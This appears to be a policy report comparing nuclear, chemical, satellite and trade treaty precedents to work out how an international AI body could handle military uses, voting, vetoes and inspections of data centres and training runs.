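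Under its founding convention, CERN has "no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results. Both rules work for particle physics, but they would conflict in an AI project, because publishing a model's weights would let any army use it. Keeping the weights secret would prevent members' armies from using the model, but engineers those members had sent to the project could still return home knowing how to build a military one.

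Intelsat's 1971 agreement barred specialised services for military purposes, but it did not stop soldiers from making ordinary telephone calls over its satellites. An AI project could similarly let a defence ministry use the shared model to translate documents and run its payroll, but refuse to train a special version for targeting. This restriction would be less secure than Intelsat's because a general model, unlike a telephone circuit, might help plan an attack if a user asked it to.

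Under a clause like paragraph 14, the member could take a copy of the model out of the project for a declared period, such as two years, and use it for ship maintenance. The project would know the dates and the general activity, but not which ships. This is workable for uranium because the agency knows how many kilograms were withdrawn and can weigh what comes back. But a navy that returns a model can keep a copy, along with everything it learned by adapting it. The clause would suit the project's chips better, because a member could withdraw 5% of them for two years and inspectors could count them when they were returned.

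Self-judgment would let each member decide which uses of the model in its own data centres were peaceful. On the Space Station, a bad decision mostly affects one module. A member of the AI project, however, might decide that using the model to plan a blockade of another member was defensive and therefore peaceful, and the victim would have helped pay for the planning. Close allies might accept that risk, but China and the United States probably would not.

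A ban on listed purposes seems better in principle but would be hard to enforce. The members could forbid the model's use in nuclear launch decisions and in attacks on each other's hospitals and power grids, and permit the rest. If the project kept the weights on its own servers, its staff could check members' requests. But no general staff would send real war plans to servers that a rival's citizens help run, so the armed forces would keep their secret work off the model whatever the charter allowed. If the project instead gave each member the weights, nobody could check the requests, and every member would in practice judge its own conduct.

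Where the weights are kept may therefore matter more than which clause the rivals choose. They could probably accept a centrally hosted model, a short list of forbidden purposes and ordinary office use by defence ministries, as long as each kept its own models for secret military work. Under the consortium that Hausenloy and his colleagues proposed, members would instead have to give up advanced military models or trust an institution they share with their rivals to supply them. The United States asked the Soviet Union for something close to this in the Baruch Plan.

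### Is it better to start without the armies?

The best argument for excluding military AI is that it lets governments begin work. The two UN initiatives on AI offer a rough test of this argument, because one excludes military AI and the other covers only military AI.

| | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel on non-military AI (2026 vote) | Against | For | For |
| UN exchange on military AI (2025 vote) | Against | For | Against |
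| REAIM, The Hague (2023) | Endorsed | Endorsed | Not invited |
| REAIM, Seoul (2024) | Endorsed | Declined | Not invited |
| REAIM, A Coruña (2026) | Declined | Declined | Not invited |

Excluding military AI may have helped win Russia's vote for the panel, but it did not win over the United States, which objects to a UN role in governing any kind of AI. A negotiator who gives up military AI to bring the United States in could therefore still fail to do so. One pair of votes is thin evidence, and a different American administration might act differently. But exclusion has another advantage under any president, because a body that never deals with armed forces has no reason to ask for their secrets, and fear of exposing secrets is one of the main reasons rivals refuse inspections.

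Critics of excluding military AI answer that this leaves out the uses most likely to kill people. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) warns that states may gradually lower the standard of civilian protection as they accept a machine's probabilities in place of a legal assessment. Participants in the June exchange worried about AI in the command of nuclear weapons, where one error could do more damage than any accident with civilian AI. A safety body that could not discuss these dangers might also mislead the public into thinking that somebody was dealing with them.

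Other forums for military AI have not produced binding rules, which weakens the argument that the body can exclude the subject because those forums exist. After more than ten years, the CCW has a definition that can be read in several ways and a mandate that leaves the legal form open, and the United States did not attend the UN exchange.

They can also reply that a body may begin with civilian AI and extend its mandate later. The nuclear precedent partly supports this, because the NPT greatly widened the IAEA's inspections about a decade after the agency began. But the agency never gained the right to inspect the nuclear powers' arsenals, the military subject that mattered most to them. The Council of Europe has excluded defence since 1949. Governments that accept a military exclusion as a temporary concession should at least write in a date for reviewing it, though if the review requires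 consensus, any member could block a change.

It would help to exclude particular duties from the body's mandate rather than military AI as a whole. The 1971 US-Soviet agreement on accidents could cover even nuclear weapons because it required a warning but no inspection. An AI charter could likewise forbid the body to inspect or assess military systems, but require every member to report an AI agent that gets into another member's hospital or power grid, whoever was running it. Armies would presumably underreport, but an army that had lost control of an agent would sometimes want the other side to know that the intrusion was not an attack. A charter that excluded all military matters would give it no agreed way to say so.

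## Who decides, and can a great power be outvoted?

Once a charter gives its members duties, somebody has to decide whether a member has broken them. In June 1946 the United States proposed that no great power be able to veto that decision in matters of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union refused. Governments have since tried several arrangements between a veto for the strongest states and an equal vote for all.

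### The Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch, a financier, represented the United States on the UN Atomic Energy Commission. He started from the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had written for the State Department that spring. The consultants wanted an international authority to own all uranium mining and every dangerous plant, and to spread the plants among countries so that no country would be far ahead if the scheme collapsed. Their plan relied on openness and cooperation more than on immediate punishment, according to a Los Alamos National Laboratory history. Baruch left more of the mining and refining to private firms and added punishment for violations.

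Under the UN Charter, any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto penalties. In the speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch told the commission that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements" on atomic weapons. He thought there would be no time for a long debate, because a government that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

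Baruch also proposed that governments set up the control system and fix the punishments before the United States stopped making bombs and disposed of the ones it had. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that the first step was a survey of Soviet resources, with nothing comparable required of the United States at that stage. Washington could have read the results and withdrawn, having given up very little. They call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Henry Wallace, the US secretary of commerce, made the same objection at the time, saying that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium and thorium, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on playing.

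Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would ban atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), cabled home that evening that one committee would organise the exchange of scientific information and another would study how to police the ban. Each state would punish violators under its own laws. Only the United States had any bombs, so it would have had to destroy all of them before anyone had designed an inspection. Gromyko also wanted to keep the veto "in any circumstances", according to Press' *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (1946).

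The dispute over the veto may have mattered less than the dispute over the order of the scheme's steps, which determined what each side would know and own if the scheme broke down halfway. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately thought the veto clause "unrealistic". Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto was probably worthless strategically, because the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war. If the Soviet Union had been caught building a bomb, a Soviet veto would not have stopped an American attack, and a majority vote would not have made an attack any safer.

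The Soviet position moved a little that autumn. In October Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist advising the delegation, warned Moscow that it seemed to oppose all verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for special inspection bodies within the Security Council system, according to Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. On 30 December the commission adopted its report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and Gromyko repeated his objection to losing the veto, according to a newspaper story by Kihss (1946), reprinted in *1946*. The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. *International Control*, a US Energy Department history published by OSTI, calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947.

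Historians disagree about whether other terms could have produced a deal, partly because they disagree about whether either side wanted one. The foreword to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's 1972 study *The Baruch Plan* calls the plan a serious attempt at control, while one historian cited by Zaidi and Dafoe thinks Baruch meant it as propaganda. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better drafting would not have saved the talks, because there were too many reasons for them to fail, and that success would have required something as drastic as Stalin's death in 1945 or a rough balance of power.

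This view seems more likely, but it depends mostly on American records, since historians have written much less about the Soviet side. Gromyko was also recalling events from decades earlier. Stalin's cables show how he and his foreign minister, Molotov, handled the talks, but not what he would have done if the United States had offered to stop making bombs at the start, because it never made that offer.

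Negotiators could easily repeat this sequencing problem with AI. If a charter began with a census of every member's data centres and left limits on the most capable models until later, the country with the best models would learn how much computing power its rival had and could then leave with its lead intact. Hatz reports a researcher's argument that a plan that locks in one nation's lead cannot look fair to the others. The leader also has reason to worry. Zaidi and Dafoe note that more nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of retaliating, whereas AI has no obvious point at which a further lead stops being useful. A leader that gave up its advantage first might therefore lose more than the United States would have in 1946.

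### Reserved seats and weighted votes

*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies on security agreements, lists as an open question how a body governing AI could balance global representation against the interests of the leading nations. Nuclear and satellite agreements offer two answers.

No member of the IAEA has a veto. Each year the outgoing Board of Governors fills 13 of the Board's 35 seats, in practice with largely the same countries. The General Conference elects the other 22 members to balance the regions. Each governor has one vote, and most decisions need only a majority of those voting. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to three, with China and Russia voting against and 11 members abstaining.

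China and Russia can accept being outvoted on the Board partly because each has a veto in the Security Council. The Board can report a breach to the Security Council, but only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member. If an AI council had no link to the Security Council, its strongest members might be less willing to accept losing a vote, since they would have no second chance to stop what followed.

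The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests has a more detailed formula for its council of 51 states, set out in the text published by CTBTO (2023), the organisation preparing to run the treaty. Africa has ten seats, for example, and Eastern Europe seven. Each region must fill at least a third of its seats with states chosen for their nuclear capabilities, which makes at least 20 seats across all regions. A region can also consider how many monitoring stations a state hosts, its expertise in monitoring and how much it pays towards the budget, and can rank these criteria as it likes. One seat per region rotates in alphabetical order. An AI charter could copy the regional ranking, so that the United States and China would not have to agree on a single worldwide measure of which states are advanced.

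Intelsat, the satellite consortium, weighted votes by investment instead. Under its interim rules of 1964, the American member, Comsat, held 61% of the votes. Important decisions needed the largest member's share plus another 12.5 percentage points, or 73.5%. Comsat therefore needed some partners' votes to pass these decisions, but the partners could not outvote it even if they all voted together.

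The other members disliked this, and the permanent agreement of 1971 changed it. Each member's investment now followed its use of the satellites, and no governor could cast more than 40% of the votes. The board could pass an important decision with the support of either at least four governors holding two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, however few votes they held. With 40%, the United States could still block the first route by itself, but it needed three other governors to block the second.

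A joint AI project could work along these lines. Members who used more computing power would pay more and have a larger say, and the double route would stop the biggest investor from blocking something that almost everyone else wanted. The formula makes less sense for an inspectorate, because the countries with the most data centres to inspect would also have the most votes on whether to inspect them. It also failed to attract the main rival, the Soviet Union, which stayed out of Intelsat until 1991 and helped found Intersputnik, where each member had one vote.

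### Consensus with and without a fallback

The UN's new permanent forum on cyber security, the Global Mechanism, held its first organisational session on 30 and 31 March 2026. States elected El Salvador as chair and confirmed that the full membership would take all decisions by consensus, according to Global Partners Digital's *First Organisational Session of the Global Mechanism on ICTs* (2026).

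The states also set up two working groups, one on specific threats and one on helping countries build their defences. Russia, with Iran's support, said the groups must also work strictly by consensus when they set agendas, make recommendations and decide how to involve outside organisations. Global Partners Digital, which campaigns on human rights online, warns that if consensus comes to mean unanimity, it will slow the work and weaken the results. If one government can keep a subject off a working group's agenda, the other members may never learn how much they agree on it.

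A government that is often in the minority has a reason to insist on this, because other states may later cite a recommendation as an accepted standard even if that government never accepted it. The same concern led to the weak final report in the autonomous weapons talks.

Under the test ban treaty, members must seek consensus but can vote if they fail to reach it. When the full conference cannot agree on a matter of substance, the president postpones the vote for 24 hours and tries to bring members together. After that, two-thirds of those voting can decide. This changes the bargaining even if nobody ever votes, because an objector that could simply refuse under pure consensus now has a reason to ask for an amendment before the others go ahead without it.

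### Snapback and the reversed veto

In 2015, Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Western governments feared that if Iran cheated after the UN lifted its sanctions, Russia or China would veto restoring them.

The negotiators' answer was snapback, a rule that restores sanctions automatically unless a new decision prevents it. Under Security Council resolution 2231, any state in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed to be a significant breach. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions on Iran lifted, or the old sanctions would return. A permanent member could use its veto to block that resolution but not to stop the sanctions from returning. Russia and China accepted this with limits. The rule would lapse after ten years, on 18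 October 2025, and the restored sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts already signed.

The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, two years after it had left the deal, arguing that resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members disagreed, and its president declined to act. The drafters had made the result automatic but had not said who would decide whether a state was entitled to start the process.

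France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the mechanism for restoring UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before it would lapse. Their reasons included Iran's stock of enriched uranium, which was far above the agreed limit. On 19 September the Security Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. Four members supported it (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine opposed it and two abstained. The resolution needed nine votes in favour, so it would have failed even if no member had a veto. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, which also got four votes. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September, New York time.

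Russia and China declared the result void. They argued that the United States had broken the deal first, and that the three European governments had failed to keep their own promises and had not completed the deal's dispute procedure before going to the Council. The Europeans replied that they had opened that procedure in January 2020 and that Iran's breaches were clear. On 18 October, Iran, Russia and China wrote to the UN that resolution 2231 and all its provisions had expired.

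The wording favours the Europeans on the question of a breach, because the resolution requires only that the complaining state "believes" one has occurred, so the clause is self-judging on this point. The complaint about procedure is stronger, since the deal did require its members to try the dispute procedure first. The Council had no mutually accepted way to settle the point. Snapback kept a veto from blocking the sanctions, but governments still have to freeze the assets and search the cargo, and two of Iran's most important partners said they had no duty to do so.

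Snapback should work better where the states that want to impose a penalty also control the benefit it takes away. Suppose the members of an AI body shared a large data centre in Switzerland, and the rules cut off an accused member after 30 days unless the council voted to keep it connected. The operators could disconnect that member without help from its allies, whereas a restored worldwide ban on selling it chips would need every exporting country to comply.

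### Who can order an inspection?

Members of an inspectorate have to decide who can send inspectors to a site that a state has not offered to open. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the test ban treaty have almost opposite rules on this.

A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection that one state demands on another's territory because it suspects a breach. FDD (2021), a hawkish Washington think tank, notes that neither the OPCW nor its director-general can start an investigation of a suspicious site on their own authority, so a member has to request it. The inspection then goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council, meaning at least 31 members, vote within 12 hours to stop it. According to *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the council may block an inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside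 the convention, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision.

Under the test ban treaty, an inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the 51 council members vote for it within 96 hours of the request. The 30-vote threshold came from one of the deals the five nuclear powers made with each other on verification, according to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997). The chairman's draft had required a simple majority (26), while China wanted two-thirds (34). China and the United States settled on 30, halfway between the two.

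Suppose an AI body has a council of 41 members. One great power and its friends hold 12 seats, a rival power and its friends hold 10, and unaligned members hold the other 19. A state in the first bloc accuses a state in the second of hiding a training run. Both states sit on the council, but neither is allowed to vote.

Under the chemical rule, the accused state's nine friends would need 31 votes to stop the inspection. Even if all 19 unaligned members joined them, they would have only 28, so the inspection would go ahead. The test ban rule, scaled to a 41-seat council, requires 25 votes to approve an inspection, so the accuser's 11 friends would need 14 of the 19 unaligned members. If a friendly state outside the council made the request instead, the bloc could cast all 12 of its votes and would need only 13 unaligned members.

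| | A member of the bloc of 12 accuses | A member of the bloc of 10 accuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspection unless 31 vote to stop it** | Goes ahead: at most 28 can vote to stop it | Goes ahead: at most 30 can vote to stop it |
| **Inspection only if 25 approve** | Needs 14 of the 19 unaligned votes | Needs 16 of the 19 unaligned votes |

Under the chemical rule, any council member with nine reliable allies on the council can get an inspection, so neither bloc can be ignored. But each can also harass the other by demanding inspections of its best laboratories whenever it likes. The council reviews afterwards whether the accuser abused its right, and may consider making it pay some of the cost. That would hardly deter a government that wanted to see inside a rival's frontier laboratory. The test ban treaty adds a more useful protection by never requiring a state to accept two inspections at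 the same time.

Under the test ban rule, the 19 unaligned members decide, and an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The accused therefore needs only six of them to abstain. A small country that buys its chips from one great power and its cloud services from another would often find it convenient to abstain, even if it thought the accusation was true.

The test ban treaty switches to the other rule once inspectors are at work. They report within 25 days, and the inspection then continues unless a majority of the whole council votes to end it. An accused state therefore has a good chance of blocking an inspection but a poorer chance of ending one. The inspectors need another majority vote to drill or to stay beyond 60 days.

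There is little practical experience to help in choosing between the two rules. By 2025 no member had ever requested a challenge inspection under the chemical convention, even though the voting rule makes one easy to obtain. The test ban treaty is not in force because states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. AI would add another difficulty, because a developer could delete records or move a copy of a model long before a council's 96 hours ran out. An AI agreement could require the accused state to preserve its records from the moment of the request, and the council could vote on access afterwards.

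### The OPCW votes on Syria

The OPCW's Executive Council can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of its members, but in practice it has generally worked by consensus, according to the OPCW's *Executive Council*. The full conference of members also generally worked by consensus until governments disagreed over Syria.

After inspectors established that chemical weapons were being used in the Syrian civil war, the Security Council set up a joint team of the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in 2015 to find out who was using them. The team blamed Syrian government forces for several attacks. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in late 2017. The United Kingdom and others then took the question to the OPCW's conference, where Russia had one vote like every other member. On 27 June 2018 the conference voted by 82 to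 24 to have the OPCW's own staff identify those responsible.

Russia argued that the convention allowed the staff to find out whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but that only the Security Council could assign blame. Giving the staff that task, it said, amounted to amending the convention. This mattered because a single negative vote can defeat an amendment, while an ordinary decision needs only two-thirds of those voting. The majority answered that the conference already had the power to oversee compliance, and that a ban on a weapon means little if nobody may say who used it. The convention's wording is general enough to support either reading, and the majority's prevailed because it had the votes.

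At the regular conference that November, members rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to review the new task and voted 99 to 27 for a budget that funded it. In April 2020 the new team concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine at Ltamenah in March 2017. A year later the conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office. Russia failed to win re-election to the Executive Council in November 2023.

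The investigation shows what a majority can do without the accused state's cooperation. Syria refused to let the team in, so the investigators relied on interviews, samples, munition fragments and satellite images. They needed nobody's permission to reach a finding, so they could publish one, but they could not make the Syrian government disclose its remaining weapons. Inspectors got much better access only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024.

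The votes also made agreement harder. Members still sought consensus at the review conferences of 2018 and 2023, but could not agree on a final document at either. Russia continued to describe the organisation as a tool of the West. Yet both Russia and China remained members, which suggests that they still preferred staying to leaving.

### Do great powers join only bodies they can block?

A common claim is that great powers join only international institutions whose decisions they can block. The United Nations is the strongest evidence for this. The Soviet Union insisted on a veto in 1945, and American officials doubted that the Senate would approve the Charter without one. The claim also fits the Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan in 1946 and the American insistence on a blocking share in Intelsat's early years.

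Great powers do not demand a veto over every decision. All five permanent members of the Security Council joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which none of them can stop a challenge inspection alone. All five also sit on the IAEA's Board, where a majority can outvote any of them. They accepted even less control in trade. Since 1995, members of the World Trade Organization have had to accept a dispute ruling unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it.

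Great powers seem to accept that others may outvote them when they keep some means of blocking the consequences. The 1998 US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, an exception the convention does not contain. Appointing appeal judges at the World Trade Organization requires consensus, and in 2017 the United States began blocking appointments. By December 2019 too few judges were left to hear a case, so a government that loses can now keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing it. Russia and China did something similar when they lost the vote on snapback, the return of UN sanctions on Iran, and declared the result void.

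The original rules still had some value despite these later refusals. American officials had to pass a law in public to give themselves an exception, and the United States complied with many trade rulings before it disabled the appeals process. But governments gave up their vetoes in the chemical convention and the trade organisation in the first half of the 1990s, when relations were unusually good. The Iran deal covered one middle-sized country that all six of the other governments wanted to keep from getting a bomb. Washington and Beijing are unlikely to give up their vetoes as readily on a council that can judge their own AI companies.

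What such a council could do by majority vote would depend on whose help each decision required. If the victims supplied the evidence, it could publish a finding that an American or Chinese AI agent had caused an accident, much as the OPCW published findings that Syria had used chemical weapons. It could suspend a member from a shared data centre. But it could inspect a laboratory in California or Hangzhou only if the host government let the inspectors in.

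## How far may inspectors go into secret sites?

Governments that let in a rival's inspectors have usually agreed beforehand which areas will be off limits. Nuclear and chemical inspectors have worked under strict limits on place, time and equipment. Some of these limits would suit data centres better than others.

### Thirteen years at the factory gate

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, including the Soviet SS-20. The Soviet Union had built the SS-20 at a plant in Votkinsk, a closed city, and still assembled a permitted long-range missile, the SS-25, there. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars, so the United States wanted to be sure that no SS-20 left in an SS-25 canister. But the plant made some of the Soviet Union's most modern missiles, and the Soviet government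 did not want Americans inside.

The two governments agreed that inspectors would live at the gate. From July 1988, up to 30 Americans could watch the exits and patrol the perimeter day and night for as long as 13 years, but could not enter the plant, according to FAS's *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. The plant declared each large shipment before it reached the gate. Inspectors let through any vehicle too small or too light to carry a banned missile, and could weigh and measure the rest. They could also scan a canister to find the length and diameter of the missile inside. The second stage of the banned SS-20 was 2.87 metres long and that of the permitted SS-25 was 3.07 metres, so inspectors could tell them apart by a difference of 20 centimetres. Eight times a year, inspectors could pick a missile and have its canister opened.

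Soviet inspectors received similar rights at a plant in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for a banned American missile. They probably had less to find there, but the burden on the two countries was roughly equal.

At other sites, the treaty's inspection protocol, reproduced by FAS, let inspectors look inside only buildings, containers and vehicles large enough to hold a banned item. If the host could show from the doorway that a room held no missile, the inspectors went no further.

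Inspection rights under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in 2001, but its limits stayed in force without inspectors for another 18 years. The treaty lapsed in August 2019, after the United States accused Russia of breaking it and withdrew, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). An AI charter could avoid such a gap by giving its limits and inspection rights the same end date.

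Watching the gate works for missiles because they are large and have to leave by road or rail, whereas a trained model can leave through a network cable. But chips arrive by lorry, so inspectors at a data centre's gate could count the chips going in and out without seeing the machines at work.

### Eighteen inspections a year

The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and gave each side 18 inspections a year. Ten were for bases with deployed weapons and eight for sites with only non-deployed weapons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design as long as the inspectors could still count them, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains.

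The two governments also exchanged lists of their weapons, notified each other of changes, and shared flight data from up to five missile launches a year, according to NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. By February 2023 they had carried out 328 inspections and sent 25,311 notifications, or about 77 per inspection, according to State Department figures reported by TribLive, so the inspections served largely to check what each side had reported. If a list gave three warheads for a missile and inspectors found four, their government would have reason to doubt every figure on the list.

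A quota on inspections protects the host from harassment and makes the inspecting side choose its targets carefully. AI inspections could work similarly. Inspectors could pick one row of servers in a data hall and count the chips after the host had covered the screens and anything else that showed what the chips were doing.

Inspections under the New START treaty stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its part in the treaty on 21 February 2023, though it promised to respect the limits and to keep exchanging information on test launches. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to *New START*. During the suspension, the United States could still see silos and submarines by satellite, but not how many warheads a missile carried. If a member expelled an AI inspectorate, its rivals would lose more than the United States did, because satellites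 reveal even less about the work inside a data centre.

### A chemical challenge inspection, hour by hour

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors go deeper into a secret site than either missile treaty did, but it gives the host several days to prepare. Once the time for the council to block a challenge inspection has run out, the deadlines run from the team's arrival at the point of entry, which is usually an airport. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives these limits for a site that the host has never declared:

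| Latest time | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before arrival | The OPCW's director-general tells the host which site the team will inspect |
| 12 hours after arrival | The host starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours | The host accepts the boundary that the accuser drew, or proposes another |
| 36 hours | The host has brought the team to the boundary |
| 108 hours | The host gives the team access to the site |
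| 84 hours after access begins | The inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it |

The accuser draws the boundary at least ten metres outside any building. The host may propose a wider one, but it must include all of the accuser's area. If the two sides haven't agreed within 72 hours of the team reaching the site, the host's boundary stands. Meanwhile, the inspectors can take air and soil samples in a band up to 50 metres wide around the boundary and check vehicles as they leave.

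Inside the boundary, the rules of managed access apply. The host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals, so that inspectors do not learn a company's recipe. It may also limit inspectors to a certain number of buildings, which they choose at random. In return, the host must make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to chemical weapons, for example by lifting part of a cover. If it does not, the inspectors cannot force their way in, but their report must describe how much access they received.

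Two of these rules would have to change for AI. One lets a host log off its computers, which would hide what the inspectors came to check. The convention also exempts people leaving the site from inspection, so an engineer could carry out a model's weights on a drive in a pocket.

No member has yet requested a challenge inspection, probably in part because the accuser has to name the site and explain its suspicion, which may expose a spy or an intercepted message. The host then has up to five days between learning the location and letting inspectors inside. If it uses that time to remove evidence, the accuser will have helped to clear a guilty government. The accused can also demand an inspection in return. A member can avoid all these risks by questioning the other government privately.

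Governments have also sometimes had ways to get inspectors in without a challenge inspection. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, described requesting one as "uncharted territory". After an attack on Douma killed about 43 people in April 2018, the OPCW's existing fact-finding mission for Syria reached Damascus on 14 April but did not enter Douma until the 21st. A challenge inspection might have been faster, since its 108-hour deadline for access would have expired on the 18th or 19th.

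Some officials and analysts fear that states will stop taking an unused inspection right seriously. The right may have deterred some breaches, but there is no good way to tell how many.

### Twenty-four days in Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran set time limits on disputes over access. IAEA inspectors who suspected undeclared nuclear work first had to explain why and consider Iran's answer. If they still wanted to visit the site, they and Iran had 14 days to agree on terms. If they failed, the dispute went to a Joint Commission made up of Iran, the six other governments and the European Union. The commission had seven days to "advise" on what Iran should do (quoted in Carnegie Endowment 2015), and five of its eight members could decide. The United States, its three European partners and the EU together had the five votes needed. According to Iran Watch's *How Will Inspections Work in Iran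 under the Nuclear Deal?*, Iran then had three more days to comply, and the procedure was to last 15 years.

The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Delayed Inspections* recalls that American experts from both parties had wanted inspectors to be able to go anywhere at any time. Critics said that 24 days gave Iran time to hide evidence. The deal's defenders replied that uranium is very hard to clean up. In 2003 Iran renovated a workshop in Tehran before letting inspectors take samples, but the inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium. The reply is convincing for work with nuclear material but less so for computer modelling of a warhead, which leaves no radioactive dust.

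AI work resembles computer modelling, so a 24-day deadline for giving inspectors access would be far too long unless the host had to preserve its records in the meantime.

### What could an AI inspectorate check?

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues split the inspectors' task into checking that a state's declared computing follows the rules and checking that the state has no large undeclared computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats finding the chips, ruling out large training runs and authenticating model tests as separate goals, so governments could agree to one and refuse the others.

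| What inspectors check | What it could show | What a rival might learn | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Whether a site holds the chips its owner declared | How much computing power the state has | Usable now, but slow and labour-intensive |
| Data-centre locations | Whether a large site is missing from the declaration | Which buildings matter most | Usable now for very large sites, doubtful for small ones |
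| Power use | Whether chips are doing the kind of work declared | How busy a site is, and when it trains models | Laboratory tests |
| Training runs | Whether a run used the code, data and computation declared | The developer's methods, unless a sealed computer does the checking | Research |
| Model tests | What a model can do, and whether the results belong to that model | The model's strengths and weaknesses | Testing is possible now, but proving which model produced the results needs more research |

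*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates visits to data centres as deployable now, but notes that they cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also cites an assessment that the most demanding kind of audit is not yet feasible. Such an audit would combine short-notice visits with destructive tests on sample chips and constant monitoring for deception.

Inspectors could check a training run without reading all the code by repeating a small part of the run. The developer would declare the run and save copies of the model at various stages. Inspectors would choose a stretch at random, and a sealed computer that both sides had examined would repeat it and compare the result with the next saved copy. Inspectors would then use power meters to check whether the declared runs accounted for all the work the chips had done. For example, if 10,000 chips ran for 30 days, or 300,000 chip-days,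 but the declared runs explained only 240,000 chip-days, inspectors would ask what the chips did in the other 60,000.

Baker and colleagues think this kind of check could work, along with security features inside the chips and with devices that monitor the traffic between them. But they acknowledge that much of the technology does not exist yet or has not faced serious attempts to defeat it. Whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence could start sooner, but they depend on how many people know about a breach and how loyal those people are.

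One of the first experiments on power use is encouraging, but very small. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single AI chip and recorded its current for 23.4 hours. A program learned to recognize the permitted states, running a finished model or sitting idle, and raised an alarm at anything else. It was given no examples of training, but it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

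The test used a model with 168 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and the operator did not tailor its evasion to the detector. The method also depends on an uncontaminated recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson contaminated that recording, the monitor could miss forbidden training. Inspectors would need to supervise the recording and then test the monitor with training they ran themselves.

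Even the low rate of false alarms could become a problem. If each of 100,000 chips had its own monitor, and each monitor raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, the inspectors would receive more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. They would have to combine the signals from many chips, which this experiment did not attempt.

### The draft agreement on superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that warns that AI could wipe out humanity, has proposed the most detailed inspection rules. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, a limit that some existing models exceeded in training, and would require approval for runs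 above 10²².

Anyone with chips whose combined computing power exceeds that of 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them at a declared site. Governments would register all such chips within 120 days and update the register every 90 days. Inspectors could be present at the sites continuously.

The limit of 16 chips is based on how slowly they work. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. But training is becoming more efficient. If the computation needed falls to a third each year, as they expect from past trends, then three years from now 16 hidden chips could match the two-year run in 27 days. The draft therefore also bans research that would make training much more efficient. This ban would be harder to enforce than the chip limit, since inspectors would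 have to interview researchers and keep track of where they worked.

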